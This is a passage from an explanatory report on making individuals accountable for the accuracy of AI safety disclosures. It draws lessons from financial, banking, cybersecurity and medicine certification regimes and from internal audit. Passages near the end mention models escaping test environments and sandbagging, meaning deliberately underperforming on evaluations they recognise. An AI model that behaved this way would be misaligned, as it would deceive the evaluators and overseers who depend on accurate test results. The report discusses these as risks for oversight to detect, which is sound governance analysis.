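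Thompson would keep fines on organisations but objects to holding only organisations accountable. He points out that individuals bear the consequences of those fines anyway, and that individual officials have to carry out any reforms. If only the organisation is accountable, its members are all equally to blame or all equally excused, whatever each of them did. He also argues that the commission made its report a poorer guide for later officials by saying nothing about individuals.

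The state fines are also small enough that a large AI company could pay one without asking who left out the crossings. The worry about candour is a good reason not to punish an engineer who reports a leak, but a much weaker reason to excuse the senior person who told the state there had been no leaks.

A company can be liable for a false disclosure and still have one officer who answers for it internally. Specialists can also sign for their own parts of the disclosure, and the board can question the officer.

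### Answering without deciding

The officer who answers for the disclosure does not have to decide whether to release the model. That decision involves customers, competitors and acceptable risk, which a committee may well judge better than one person. The officer can vouch for a disclosure that reports the risks accurately even if they think the release is a mistake.

There is a good reason to separate approving the release from answering for the disclosure. If she had approved the release herself, a frank account of the two crossings would invite people to question her decision, and she would be tempted to write a milder account. But a committee is badly suited to answering for the disclosure, because when a regulator asks why the crossings are missing, each member can reply that another member was responsible for that part.

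The one decision the accountable person must make is whether a filing is ready to submit. In practice, this gives her some power over releases. If she holds back the transparency report that California requires for a new model, the company has to delay the launch or break the law. Executives with a launch date to meet will pressure her to approve the report.

A company should decide in advance what happens if the accountable person and the chief executive disagree about the wording of a disclosure. It could let the chief executive overrule her, provided the chief executive signs in her place and the board receives her objection the same day. She would not have to answer for a sentence she had opposed, and the chief executive would have to read the disputed evidence or take responsibility for not reading it.

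## What personal certification has achieved in other industries

For years, executives, bankers, security chiefs and drug makers have been personally accountable for documents and products, at the risk of fines, bans or prison. Their record shows whether naming a responsible person makes disclosures more accurate outside a laboratory.

| Regime | Who signs or answers | What the person asserts | What the person risks |
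|---|---|---|---|
| US company accounts, since 2002 | Chief executive and chief financial officer | The report is accurate to their knowledge, and they have evaluated the company's controls | Civil penalties; up to 20 years in prison for a wilfully false certification |
| UK banking, since 2016 | Each senior manager, for a written list of duties | No set statement; the manager must take reasonable steps to prevent breaches | Unlimited fines and a ban from the industry |
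| New York cybersecurity, with two signatures since 2024 | Highest-ranking executive and security chief | The company materially complied last year, or which rules it broke | Possible action by the regulator, whose best-known penalties have fallen on companies |
| EU medicines | A "Qualified Person" | This batch meets the law and the terms of its licence | Suspension, professional discipline and national penalties |

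### Company accounts in the United States

Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in July 2002, after accounting frauds at Enron, WorldCom and other large companies. Section 302 requires the chief executive and chief financial officer to certify every quarterly and annual report. Under the U.S. Code (2010), each officer must state that they have reviewed the report and that, based on their knowledge, it contains no untrue statement of a material fact and no omission of a material fact that makes it misleading.

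They must also state that they designed the company's controls to bring material information to their attention, evaluated those controls, and told the auditors and the board's audit committee about serious weaknesses and any fraud by managers.

Section 906 adds a second certification, which carries criminal penalties under the U.S. Code's *Crimes and Criminal Procedure*. The penalties apply only if an officer certifies a report knowing that it breaks the rules, so carelessness is not a crime under this section. The maximum is 10 years in prison and a $1 million fine, or 20 years and $5 million if the officer does so wilfully.

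A third provision, section 304, avoids the problem of proving what an officer knew. If misconduct forces a company to correct its accounts, both officers must repay any bonuses they received, and any profits they made from selling the company's shares, in the 12 months after the faulty report. The text does not require either of them to have taken part in the misconduct.

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates listed companies, did not expect the officers to check much themselves. Its *Certification of Disclosure in Companies' Quarterly and Annual Reports* (2002) described certifying as reading each report and thinking critically about it, and estimated that this would add five hours to the work on a foreign company's annual report. An officer can't audit a multinational in five hours, so the certification is only as reliable as the information other people give the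 officer who signs.

### How sub-certification works

Companies deal with this by first collecting signatures from people below the chief executive. Each quarter, the finance department sends a questionnaire to the people who run divisions and those who keep the divisions' books. The recipients confirm that their figures are complete, list any exceptions and sign. The finance department follows up on the exceptions, and the chief executive signs last.

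The act does not require any of this, but it has become routine. EY's *How sub-certification can strengthen disclosure governance* describes a survey of 102 public companies, and Ervine (2026) summarises the results in *Sub-Certifications Are a Common Practice with Significant Variation*. Ninety-two per cent of the companies collect sub-certifications every quarter, usually from more than ten people. But 68 per cent of those that use them send everyone the same form, and 44 per cent run the process separately from the committee that decides what to disclose.

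An AI company that copied the common practice would send its head of hacking tests a form written for accountants. The form might cover unrecorded debts but not discarded test results, so the head of testing could honestly sign it even if some results had been discarded.

Sub-certifications also protect the top executive. A prosecutor who has to prove that the executive knew of a problem will struggle if thirty subordinates signed assurances that there was none. Stephen Poss, a lawyer quoted by Compliance Week, warned executives against relying on sub-certifications alone: "Subcertifications are not a substitute for diligence and knowledge."

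Sub-certifications may even discourage employees from reporting bad news to those above them. Lowe, Pope and Samuels (2015), in *An Examination of Financial Sub-certification and Timing of Fraud Discovery*, ran an experiment about employees who know that a superior has committed fraud. When the superior had signed a sub-certification denying any fraud, participants felt less personal responsibility to report it and were less likely to say they would. It made no difference whether the fraud was discovered before or after the company filed its report.

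This study measured intentions in an imagined case, but the same could easily happen in a testing team. Once the head of testing has signed that no result crossed the threshold, a junior tester who knows of two crossings may feel the matter is closed. The company should also ask the tester, and send the answer directly to the safety officer rather than through the head of testing.

### HealthSouth

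Richard Scrushy of HealthSouth, an Alabama company that ran rehabilitation clinics, was the first chief executive to face charges under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. The company had overstated its earnings by about $2.7 billion. The Department of Justice charged that HealthSouth's finance chief, Weston Smith, and others knowingly filed a false certification on or about August 14, 2002, two weeks after the act became law.

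Smith testified that he had planned to quit rather than sign, because the new law frightened him. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Ex-Finance Chief Says Scrushy Intimidated*, he said Scrushy talked him out of quitting in a private meeting by describing plans to end the fraud. If Smith told the truth, the signature requirement partly achieved what Congress wanted, because it made a man who knew the accounts were false want to stop. But his boss still wanted the report filed.

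Scrushy's lawyers said his subordinates had committed the fraud and hidden it from him. Fifteen former executives had pleaded guilty, and five former finance chiefs testified against him. In June 2005 the jury acquitted him on all 36 counts, as CBS News' *Ex-HealthSouth CEO Acquitted* reports. The network's legal analyst thought Scrushy benefited from being tried in his home town, where he was known for his generosity, so the jury may explain the verdict as much as the law does.

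Smith, who had come forward, got 27 months in prison, which could discourage others from confessing. JURIST's *HealthSouth whistle-blower sentenced to 27 months in prison, $1.5 million fine* (2005) describes his sentence as the harshest in the case up to then.

Scrushy did pay in the civil courts, where claimants don't have to prove their case beyond reasonable doubt. He settled with the SEC for $81 million in 2007, and in 2009 a court found him liable for $2.88 billion, according to JURIST's *Former HealthSouth CEO found liable for $2.88 billion* (2009). Civil penalties look like a more realistic threat than criminal ones to a senior person who can say that subordinates hid the truth.

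However, Steinberg and Steinberg (2025) found in *Unflexed Muscle* that the SEC almost never enforces the certification rule against executives of companies in the S&P 500, an index of large American firms. In a summary for the CLS Blue Sky Blog (2025), they count fewer than two dozen certification cases against chief executives and finance chiefs from 2020 to 2024. The SEC brought 784 enforcement actions of all kinds in the 2023 financial year alone.

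Steinberg and Steinberg read the rule as covering negligence, yet the SEC has never brought a case based only on a negligent certification. It usually adds a certification charge to a fraud case it would have brought anyway. Fraud law already covers executives who lie, so certification is most useful against those who sign without asking questions, and the SEC has neglected that use.

### Whether the accounts became more accurate

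Several studies looked at how share prices reacted to the first certifications. In June 2002, a month before the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, the SEC ordered the heads of 947 large companies to certify their accounts under oath, 688 of them by August 14. *Is CEO Certification of Earnings Numbers Value-Relevant?* (Bhattacharya, Groznik and Haslem, 2007) found that the share prices of those 688 companies did not react significantly, whether or not their executives certified. Haslem said in *FSU researcher* (Yeager, 2007) that investors had already worked out which companies had good accounts.

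*CEOs'/CFOs' Swearing by the Numbers* (Chang, Chen and colleagues, 2006) studied the same order and found that certifying companies' shares did rise more than expected. The gains were larger at companies under investigation and at clients of Arthur Andersen, Enron's auditor. *Stock Market Reaction to Financial Statement Certification by Bank Holding Company CEOs* (Hirtle, 2003) found a gain of 0.85 to 1 per cent at 40 bank holding companies, and larger gains at banks whose business was harder for outsiders to assess.

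If the positive results are right, a signature reassures people most when they can't check the facts themselves. An official who has only a quarterly summary of an AI company's tests is in that position. But share prices show whether investors believed the signature, and investors could have been wrong to believe it.

Lobo and Zhou (2006), in *Did Conservatism in Financial Reporting Increase after the Sarbanes-Oxley Act?*, found that companies reported lower *discretionary accruals* after the act, meaning that managers made less use of judgment calls about income and costs that can make a year's results look better. The certification rule came soon after Enron's collapse and together with a new audit regulator, so the drop can't be attributed to the rule alone.

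The evidence on controls is more discouraging. Section 404 of the act requires companies to report serious weaknesses in their financial controls, and auditors to attest to those reports. Rice and Weber (2011), in *How Effective is Internal Control Reporting under SOX 404?*, studied companies that had such weaknesses when they issued accounts they later had to correct. Only 32.4 per cent had reported the weaknesses. The rest, and their auditors, had declared the controls effective.

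That sample leaves out companies that reported a weakness and fixed it before it caused a misstatement in their accounts, so the figure may understate how well the reports work. Even so, two-thirds of the companies in the sample gave no warning when investors most needed one.

Rice and Weber then worked with Biyu Wu to study 659 companies that corrected their accounts, of which 134 had reported weaknesses beforehand. According to the American Accounting Association's *Now further reason for doubt about SOX 404*, those 134 were about 6 per cent more likely than the others to face an SEC case, 5 to 10 per cent more likely to face a class action, and 15 to 26 per cent more likely to lose a top executive. The study allowed for the size of the misstatement and the market's reaction to it.

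The likely reason is that managers who have reported a weakness can't later claim they didn't know about it. California has used OpenAI's own disclosures against it in a similar way. A regulator that wants AI executives to report bad results has to give better treatment to those who report than to those who stay silent, and the SEC's record shows that this doesn't happen automatically.

Two rules about auditors come closer to testing the effect of naming a person, separate from other changes. Britain required the *engagement partner*, the person in charge of an audit, to sign the audit report personally. *Costs and Benefits of Requiring an Engagement Partner Signature* (Carcello and Li, 2013) found that in the first year fewer companies showed signs of managed earnings, and that auditors issued more reports with reservations.

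The United States adopted a milder version in 2017, requiring audit firms to name the partner on a separate form. Cunningham and colleagues compared companies that came under the rule with others that had reported just before it started. According to CPA Practice Advisor, they found no significant effect on eight of nine measures of audit quality. Quality improved around that time regardless of the rule, so a simple before-and-after comparison would have wrongly attributed the improvement to it.

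The results may differ because the British partner signs the audit report itself, while the American partner's name goes on a form that few investors will open. They may also differ because American partners already worked under strict oversight, as the rule's opponents had argued beforehand, according to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Do Investors Care Who Led the Audit?* (2024). Either way, New York's AI law, with its list of three contacts, resembles the American form more than the British signature.

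### Senior managers in British banks

After the 2008 financial crisis, British regulators found it hard to penalise top bankers, who could say that a failure happened in someone else's department or that a committee made the decision. The Senior Managers and Certification Regime, which began for banks in March 2016, is meant to establish who is in charge before anything goes wrong.

Regulators must approve each senior manager in advance. The bank files a *statement of responsibilities* for each manager, listing what that person answers for, and a map showing how the duties fit together. The regulator can use these documents to see whether duties overlap or have been left out. The bank must also certify every year that less senior staff who could do serious harm are fit for their jobs.

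When a bank breaks a rule, the regulator can penalise the manager in charge of that area if it proves that the manager did not take the steps that someone in the post could reasonably have taken to prevent the breach. Parliament originally put the burden of proof on the manager, but abandoned that version before it took effect.

Senior managers must also tell regulators anything the regulators would reasonably expect to know, even if no one has asked. American AI laws impose no such duty on individuals. A head of safety with that duty would have to report two threshold crossings even if the form had no box for them.

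The regulators' evidence on results comes mostly from the people they regulate. In a 2020 evaluation by the Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervises banks' soundness, about 95 per cent of the firms surveyed said the rules had a positive effect on individual behaviour. Firms have little reason to tell their supervisor that its main reform has failed, so the survey is weak evidence that conduct improved and somewhat stronger evidence that banks found the rules tolerable.

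Penalties have been rare. Of the three that stand out in the regime's first nine years, two were against Jes Staley, the former chief executive of Barclays. Regulators fined him £642,430 in 2018 for trying to identify a whistleblower.

The second case was about a misleading letter. In 2019 the Financial Conduct Authority asked Barclays about Staley's relationship with the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein. The bank's chairman replied with a letter, approved by Staley, saying that the two men had not been close. The authority later obtained emails that showed otherwise and banned Staley from senior posts in the industry. In June 2025 a tribunal upheld the ban, with a fine of £1.1 million. It was sensible to punish Staley, who knew the facts, rather than the chairman who sent the letter. Under a rule that held only the signatory responsible, Staley could have escaped punishment.

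The third case concerned Carlos Abarca, the chief information officer of TSB, a retail bank. In April 2018 TSB moved its customers to a new computer platform that a sister company, SABIS, had built and would run. The platform failed at once and disrupted service for many of the bank's 5.2 million customers. Regulators fined TSB £48.65 million, and in April 2023 the Prudential Regulation Authority fined Abarca £81,620.

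The authority found that Abarca had not taken reasonable steps to ensure that TSB supervised SABIS properly. He had relied on SABIS's assurance that it was ready, without inquiring enough into the suppliers SABIS depended on. An AI executive who accepts a one-page assurance from the head of testing, and doesn't ask how the tests were run, would be in much the same position. The case shows that a regulator can penalise someone who never lied for failing to make reasonable inquiries, although doing so took five years and the fine was one that a senior banker could afford.

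In July 2025 the British Treasury proposed to halve the regime's burden on firms by taking the annual certification of junior staff out of statute and requiring advance approval for fewer posts. The regulators proposed simpler paperwork as a first step and planned to settle those rules in 2026. The proposals kept the statements of responsibilities and the reasonable-steps duty, so the complaint was mainly about forms and delays. An AI regulator could start by applying those two requirements to a handful of people at each company.

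### Cybersecurity

Security chiefs have the existing job most similar to an AI safety officer's. They test systems against attackers who keep improving, they can never prove that a system is safe, and their reports can embarrass the company or help criminals.

A 2017 rule from New York's Department of Financial Services, which will also run the office for the state's AI law, requires banks, insurers and other licensed firms to make a yearly cybersecurity filing. At first, one senior officer or the board certified that the company complied. Since April 2024, the highest-ranking executive and the security chief have both had to sign, with enough data and documents to support the filing. The company must keep those records for five years.

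Under the newer version, if the company did not materially comply, the two officers instead sign an acknowledgement that says which rules it broke, how seriously it broke them, and when it will fix the problem. An officer who knows of a gap no longer has to choose between a false certificate and no filing. The same form would suit AI companies. A safety officer could sign that the company followed its safety framework except in two evaluations, and explain what went wrong in them.

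The department does penalise false certificates, but in two cases from 2022 the company paid the penalty, not the person who signed. The cruise company Carnival, which was licensed to sell insurance, agreed to pay $5 million after several breaches. It had certified compliance for years in which it had not fully introduced multi-factor authentication, the second check after a password. Robinhood's cryptocurrency business paid $30 million for a wider set of failings that included an improper certification.

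Individuals have faced court in two better-known cases, neither of which began with a certification. Joe Sullivan was Uber's security chief in 2016, when the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) was investigating the company over an earlier breach. Ten days after he testified to the FTC under oath, hackers told Uber they had taken a new set of data, which covered about 57 million riders and drivers.

Sullivan did not tell the FTC. He arranged to pay the hackers $100,000 through a programme meant for researchers who report flaws, and had them sign agreements that falsely stated they had taken no data. A jury convicted him in October 2022 of obstructing the FTC and concealing a felony. The judge sentenced him to three years' probation, and a federal appeals court upheld the conviction in March 2025.

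The conviction in the Uber case depended on active concealment from a regulator during an investigation, though many security chiefs saw the case as a warning about their job. An AI safety officer who hid a model's escape from a test environment while a state attorney general was asking about escapes could face a similar charge, even without having signed any filing. Prosecutors did not charge Uber's then chief executive.

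The deception was less clear in the SolarWinds case. Russian hackers had inserted malicious code into the company's software, which thousands of organisations then installed. In October 2023 the SEC sued the company and its security chief, Timothy Brown, for fraud. It alleged that a statement on the company's website described strong passwords and access controls while Brown and his colleagues were discussing serious weaknesses in both. The SEC also pointed out that Brown had signed sub-certifications that executives relied on for their own filings.

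In July 2024 a judge threw out most of the case. He rejected the SEC's argument that the law on accounting controls covers cybersecurity, and found the company's warnings to investors adequate. He allowed the claims about the website statement to go ahead, against Brown as well as the company. The SEC dropped the rest of the case in November 2025, so no court decided whether Brown had misled anyone.

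Brown spent two years as a defendant in a case that ended without a finding. Anyone considering a job as an accountable officer for AI safety will notice that, and also that the surviving claims were based on comparing a public assurance with internal messages. A system card could be compared with an AI company's internal messages in the same way.

### Medicines

The European Union requires every drug manufacturer to have at least one Qualified Person. Before a batch can go on sale, this person must certify in a register open to inspectors that the manufacturer made and tested it according to the law and the medicine's licence.

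EU law normally requires the Qualified Person to have completed a university course of at least four years in pharmacy, medicine, chemistry, biology or a related subject, and to have two years' practical experience of testing medicines at a licensed manufacturer. People who took longer courses need less experience. The authorities know who the Qualified Person is and can suspend them while investigating a failure.

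EU guidance lets the Qualified Person rely on audits of other factories and on written confirmations from other Qualified Persons instead of repeating every test, for example when one plant makes the tablets and another packs them. The person who certifies the finished batch must still check that those confirmations exist and that every step is covered. This is sub-certification with two improvements: the people who confirm the earlier steps have recognised training of their own, and the final signature comes before the sale.

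It is hard to tell how much the Qualified Person contributes to the safety of European medicines. Inspectors also visit the factories, laboratories test the samples and regulators approve the processes, and no good comparison separates their effects. But the Qualified Person clearly has the power to block a doubtful batch that a manager wants to ship. The company can't legally ship it unless another Qualified Person agrees to sign.

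### What carries over to AI evaluations

Accountants and pharmacists work to settled standards. A licence might require a tablet to contain between 95 and 105 per cent of the stated dose, and two competent laboratories should agree on whether it does. AI evaluators have no such standards, as METR's widely differing estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol showed. An AI executive's certificate that a model "is safe" would provide little assurance, because nobody yet knows how to measure that.

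An officer can still certify how the company got its results and whether it reported them. Whether the index lists all 60 evaluations is a question of fact, like whether a batch record is complete.

Accounting also has a standard for statements that are literally true but misleading. Certifying officers must state that the financial information "fairly presents" the company's condition, which the SEC explained requires more than compliance with accounting rules. The officers must also consider whether the company chose suitable methods and included whatever else readers need for an accurate picture. The sentence "In standard testing, the model did not reach our threshold" could be literally true but would fail this standard, because it omits the stronger prompting that readers need to know about.

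The qualifications would be harder to copy. No degree or professional body certifies people to judge AI evaluations, and a law that listed required fields of study today would probably exclude some of the best testers. Legislators could require relevant experience and access to specialists, and leave the details to a regulator that can change them.

The timing of certification is easier to copy from other industries. American executives certify financial results after the quarter has ended, while a Qualified Person certifies a batch of medicine before it leaves the warehouse. An officer should sign for an AI model before its release, or before the company's own staff start to depend on it, while a correction can still prevent harm.

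The evidence from these regimes best supports a limited claim, that people who have to sign start asking questions and build ways of getting answers, as the spread of sub-certification shows. It does not prove that signing makes disclosures true. Regulators have seldom pursued careless executives at large companies, and frontier developers are either large companies or fast becoming so. If an AI certification law copied the wording of Sarbanes-Oxley and was enforced the way the SEC has enforced that law, many executives would sign, but few of those who did so carelessly would face consequences.

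### Securities law at AI developers

The chief executives and finance chiefs of Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta already certify their companies' reports every quarter under section 302, because these frontier developers list their shares in the United States. In its 2002 release, the SEC concluded that Congress wanted officers to certify that reports include the material non-financial information the rules require. The SEC also said that a company's procedures should capture information about developments and risks in its business.

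At a listed AI developer, a safety finding could determine whether the officers' certification of a quarterly report is true. Suppose tests show that the company's next model can't go on sale without protections that will take six months to build. If the company tells investors in its quarterly report that the launch is on schedule, the report is misleading, and officers who knew about the test results have made a false certification. If nobody told them, the company's disclosure procedures probably failed.

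In 2018 Alphabet's staff discovered that a flaw in Google+ had exposed users' data, and warned in an internal memo that disclosure would attract regulators. Alphabet then told investors in its next two quarterly reports that its risks had not materially changed. A federal appeals court allowed shareholders to sue over those reports in 2021, and Alphabet settled for $350 million in 2024. Shareholders could make the same argument against a developer that warns investors its models "could" escape from a test environment when one already has.

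Securities law protects investors, though, and their concerns may differ from those of public safety. A result that delays a product by six months could easily be material to investors. If a model gave a novice real help with a pathogen and engineers fixed the safeguard within a week, the incident might not affect the profits of a company as big as Alphabet. Its executives could then leave it out of the quarterly report without breaking any securities rule.

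In a 2024 case about Macquarie Infrastructure, the Supreme Court ruled that an omission does not violate the main rule against securities fraud unless it makes another statement misleading. A company that tells investors nothing about its hacking evaluations therefore faces less legal risk than one that describes them in part.

The certification covers quarterly and annual reports, but not the documents in which companies usually report safety findings, such as system cards, summaries sent to Cal OES and Model Reports for the EU. It also doesn't cover the short reports that listed companies file when something important happens between quarters. Investors could still sue over a false system card, as the SEC did over SolarWinds' website, but no executive will have certified it.

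Anthropic filed to go public in October 2026. Once its shares trade publicly, its chief executive and finance chief will have to certify its periodic reports, as their counterparts at other public companies do. Anthropic earns its money from its models, so a finding that restricts one of them is much more likely to be material than it would be at Microsoft, where AI is one business among several.

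The registration statement, the document used to sell shares, carries a stricter duty than the certifications that follow it. The chief executive, the finance chief and a majority of the directors must sign it. If it contains a material misstatement or omission, investors can sue each signer without proving that the signer knew about it. The company has almost no defence, but a director or officer can escape liability by showing that they made a reasonable investigation and had good grounds to believe what they signed.

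A reasonable investigation by a director of an AI company should include asking what the safety evaluations found. A director who had never seen the list of discarded results but signed a statement that the company tests its models rigorously would struggle to defend themselves in court if one of those results later moved the share price.

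## Separating those who build, those who check and those who answer

A director who wants to know what the safety evaluations found has to rely on other people, and those who know most about the tests usually want the model released. Suppose the head of product at the company with 60 hacking evaluations has promised customers a launch in March, and his bonus depends on it. Even if he doesn't lie about the two threshold crossings, his incentives could bias his account of them. He could find the argument that customers will never prompt the model so forcefully a little more convincing than he would if he had nothing to gain.

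*Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (Schuett, 2023) points out that the people who test a model during training are often the people developing it. They have strong reasons to move quickly, so they may play down a worrying result without realising it. They have even more reason to judge safeguards adequate when a safety framework would otherwise require a pause, which would be extremely expensive.

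People with no stake in the launch can still judge it badly. Outside directors work part-time and depend on executives for information, and Schuett warns that executives may tell them what they want to hear. People who check only the paperwork can also miss what staff actually do. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of Equifax, the credit agency that hackers breached in 2017. Equifax had risk registers and written policies for handling incidents, but its staff had left known weaknesses unpatched.

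A company needs people who understand the tests and people who don't profit from the release. Few people meet both conditions, so the company has to divide the work between the two groups.

### The three lines model

Most listed companies divide responsibility for managing risk according to the *three lines model*, which is especially popular with banks. The first line is the managers and staff who build and sell the product and manage its risks. The second line is specialists, such as risk and compliance staff, who help the first line and challenge its decisions. The third line is *internal audit*, a team that checks the company's controls and reports to the board instead of the managers it checks.

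The second and third lines both check, but they tell the board different things. Schuett explains that a chief risk officer reports how large the risks are, while the head of internal audit tells the board how far it can trust that report. At the invented company, the risk officer might report that the model stayed below the danger threshold, and the head of audit might add that the testing team compiled its list of tests by hand and left out two.

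The Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA), the profession's global association, revised the Three Lines Model in July 2026. The revision kept the core structure and expanded the discussion of accountability and independence, according to *The IIA Updates Its Statement of Position on the Three Lines Model* (Mims, 2026). The IIA's *Statements of Position* says the new version is aimed mainly at boards. The new version also calls for safeguards when a head of audit takes on second-line work.

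That overlap is common. In a survey described in the IIA's *New research highlights increased synergy between internal audit and risk management*, roughly 32 per cent of internal audit leaders had at least some second-line involvement. At an AI company, a head of audit who helped write the safety framework would later have to judge whether it was any good.

### Commitment 8 of the EU Code

The EU's Code of Practice follows the same division. Under Commitment 8, companies that signed the Code must clearly define who is responsible for managing systemic risks, at every level of the organisation. Measure 8.1 lists four responsibilities and describes one acceptable way to assign them.

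| Responsibility | What it involves | Who holds it under the listed allocation |
|---|---|---|
| Oversight | Supervising how the company assesses and reduces risk | A board committee, such as a risk or audit committee, or another independent body |
| Ownership | Managing the risks and the response to serious incidents | Executives who run research or product development, who delegate parts to their managers |
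| Support and monitoring | Helping and checking the owners, and conducting risk assessments | At least one executive, such as a chief risk officer, who does not run research or product development |
| Assurance | Telling the board, or another independent body, whether the company's risk processes are adequate | A head of internal audit or similar, with a supporting team and outside auditors as appropriate |

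The executives who gain most from a release can also stop a training run or pay for a better safeguard, which is a reason to give them ownership of the risks despite their conflict of interest. If only the safety department owned the risks, the head of product could treat the open internet connection in the hacking test as somebody else's problem.

Under the Code, the executive responsible for support and monitoring "must not also be responsible" for the business activities that may produce the risk, such as research and product development. A company therefore can't give this role to its head of research, because the same person would then set the launch date and assess whether the model was safe enough to meet it.

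The rule separates jobs but doesn't remove every personal interest in the release. A chief risk officer who owns shares still profits if the launch goes well. Measure 8.3, on risk culture, partly addresses this. Its examples of a healthy culture include pay and other incentives that discourage excessive risk-taking, and enough independence for staff to assess risks without bias.

A company that follows all four parts of the listed allocation, as appropriate for its models' risks, is presumed to have fulfilled Measure 8.1, so the AI Office would start by assuming that it has assigned its responsibilities properly. A company can lawfully choose another structure, but it loses that presumption and may have to explain why its arrangement is clear and suitable. For example, a laboratory whose executives all do research might give the monitoring job to an independent council. Smaller companies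 have simpler options, such as making one director mainly responsible for oversight.

The presumption covers only the assignment of responsibilities. Samwald and colleagues state at the start of the Code that following it isn't conclusive evidence of compliance with the AI Act.

Measure 8.2 requires the company's management bodies to oversee the allocation of staff, money, computing power, and access to information and knowledge to everyone with one of the four responsibilities. A safety officer could cite this measure when asking for 17 days to read the findings, a virologist to check the biology tests, and computing time to repeat an invalid test. The Code sets no amounts and requires only that the resources be appropriate to the risks.

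The AI Office can check much of this. A company must describe in its safety framework how it allocates these responsibilities, and the office sees the framework unredacted. The company must also keep track of key decisions in its risk management and show them to the office on request.

Commitment 8 does not require anyone to sign for the accuracy of a Model Report. The Code treats a report as "confirmed" once it has the approvals the company's own procedures require, so each company decides who approves the report and what that approval means.

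### The White House Accord

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and six technology executives signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The executives came from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, according to The Tribune's *Trump-Tech czars sign morally binding accord on super intelligence*. Meta signed this accord although it refused to sign the EU Code.

Each company committed to four layers of controls and audits:

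- internal controls that monitor models' abilities and alignment during training and deployment, in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and that keep models from hacking or entering systems in unintended ways;
- an internal team that makes sure the controls work and that the company fixes any problems;
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator that assesses whether the controls work;
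- an independent committee of the board that receives reports from the teams running the controls and from the internal and external auditors, and makes sure the company fixes what they find.

The first layer corresponds roughly to the first line of the three lines model, and the board committee to the EU's oversight role. The internal team is harder to place because it checks controls, as internal auditors do, but also has to ensure that problems get fixed, which is closer to second-line work. The accord has no equivalent of the EU rule separating the monitoring executive from research and product development, so a company could put the internal team under its head of product without breaking its commitments.

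The accord is voluntary. Trump called it "morally binding", but National Law Review's *Trump’s AI Accord* notes that it creates no legal requirement, sets no penalties and puts no federal agency in charge of supervision. The accord also does not specify what an auditor must test. Companies can choose their own auditors, which Cato Institute's *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* counts as an advantage because it avoids the problems of government licensing. The same article adds that the Federal Trade Commission might be able to act against a company that broke its promises, because the companies made them publicly.

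Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports that on December 3, 2026, the White House announced dates for putting the accord into practice.

| Date | What the companies agreed to |
|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | Form the internal team, hire the outside auditor, and announce a process for putting internal controls in place |
| January 31, 2027 | Have minimum standards for those controls in place |
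| January 31, 2027 | "Aim to" have the independent board committee meet to review compliance |

The commitment on the board committee has the weakest wording, since a company that aimed to hold the meeting and failed would not have broken it. Companies must also hire auditors a month before the minimum standards are due, so an auditor who starts promptly may have little to audit against. TNOnline's *EUA*, a Brazilian account of the same statement, adds that the companies will coordinate through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, and that they stressed the need for standards to audit their internal controls.

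The accord does not name an accountable officer at any company or require one. Six executives signed it in their own names, promising how their companies would behave, but none of them vouched for the truth of a system card or a government filing.

All four layers also concern whether controls work, and none expressly covers what the company tells anyone about its findings. At the invented company, an outside auditor could confirm that the monitoring software detected both threshold crossings without ever opening the California summary that omitted them.

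### What internal audit can add

Schuett had already applied the three lines to AI companies in *Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (2022). The later article focuses on the third line because no frontier developer appeared to have an internal audit team when Schuett wrote it.

Part of the argument is that a company's evaluations can be wrong in ways its testers are unlikely to notice. The testers may never have tested a particular ability, so auditors should examine how the company chooses its tests and learn what its competitors test. Laboratory results may not hold in the real world, so auditors could check how well early results predict later ones to judge how much weight a result deserves. They could also sit in on the meetings where staff interpret the results, and challenge interpretations that favor launching on schedule.

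A harder problem is that most evaluations record what a model does but not why. A model that could recognise a test might deliberately do badly on it, which researchers call *sandbagging*. Schuett suggests that auditors with enough technical skill could test for this themselves.

Internal audit would also give the board a source of information that executives don't control. OpenAI's directors dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023, reportedly because they felt he had withheld important information from them. Altman soon returned, and some of those directors had to resign. Schuett doesn't claim that an audit team would have changed the outcome. But directors who suspect that their chief executive is misleading them need to be able to ask someone else who can see the company's files.

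The depth of an audit determines what auditors could report. Gomez and colleagues distinguish audits of the model, of the systems around it, and of the company's governance. For the 60 hacking evaluations, model auditors would check whether the tests measured the model's real ability. Systems auditors would check whether the practice network was sealed, and might well have found the open connection. Governance auditors would check whether the people who approved the release learned of the crossings, and whether the company's disclosures were honest.

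Governance audits need the least money and technical skill, and their findings stay valid longest, so a company in a hurry will probably start with one. But auditors who only interview executives and read minutes could miss a problem like Equifax's. To audit a disclosure properly, they should trace results from the computing logs to the filing.

Gomez and colleagues favour an in-house head of audit who can bring in outside specialists. An entirely internal team may not look independent. If the team is entirely external, the company has to send out its most sensitive data, and the auditors may also hope to sell it consulting services. Monzo, a British bank, outsourced all its internal audit in 2018 and had brought most of it in-house by 2024. An AI company with a December deadline might reasonably also start with outside auditors and bring the work in-house later.

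In most industries, auditors review high-risk areas once a year, but Gomez and colleagues put the gap between major frontier models at about 110 days, so a yearly AI audit would come after three or more releases. A rapid review, which gives more limited assurance, takes six to eight weeks. It could examine one release before the next, but could not finish within a 30-day federal testing window. Automated checks could run continuously, for example by comparing the test index with the computing logs every night.

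Auditors also need access, because if they see only policies and organisation charts, they can confirm what the company intended to do but not what it did. Professional standards require them to tell the board when restricted access has weakened their conclusions. Companies can limit the security risk of giving access without refusing it. OpenAI, for example, gave Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, time-limited access to the internal reasoning of two models and limited how fast it could use them.

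Schuett acknowledges that audits annoy busy people and can delay a release. OpenAI spent six months on safety work before releasing GPT-4, and Schuett thinks an audit might have added weeks or months by finding flaws in the risk assessment. A delay can still be worth it to the company if it prevents mistakes like those Alphabet's Bard chatbot made in a public demonstration, after which Alphabet lost about $100 billion in market value.

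Senior managers can also capture an audit team informally, even if it officially reports to the board. The team also needs expertise in both auditing and AI. Few people have both, and auditors have traditionally specialised in finance. Schuett recommends training some auditors in AI and some AI governance experts in auditing. Until more people have both skills, an audit team that is good at finding missing signatures may still fail to recognise a badly designed virology test.

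### An allocation for one company

The invented company could combine the EU's four responsibilities with one accountable officer as follows.

| Task | Who does it | Whom they answer to |
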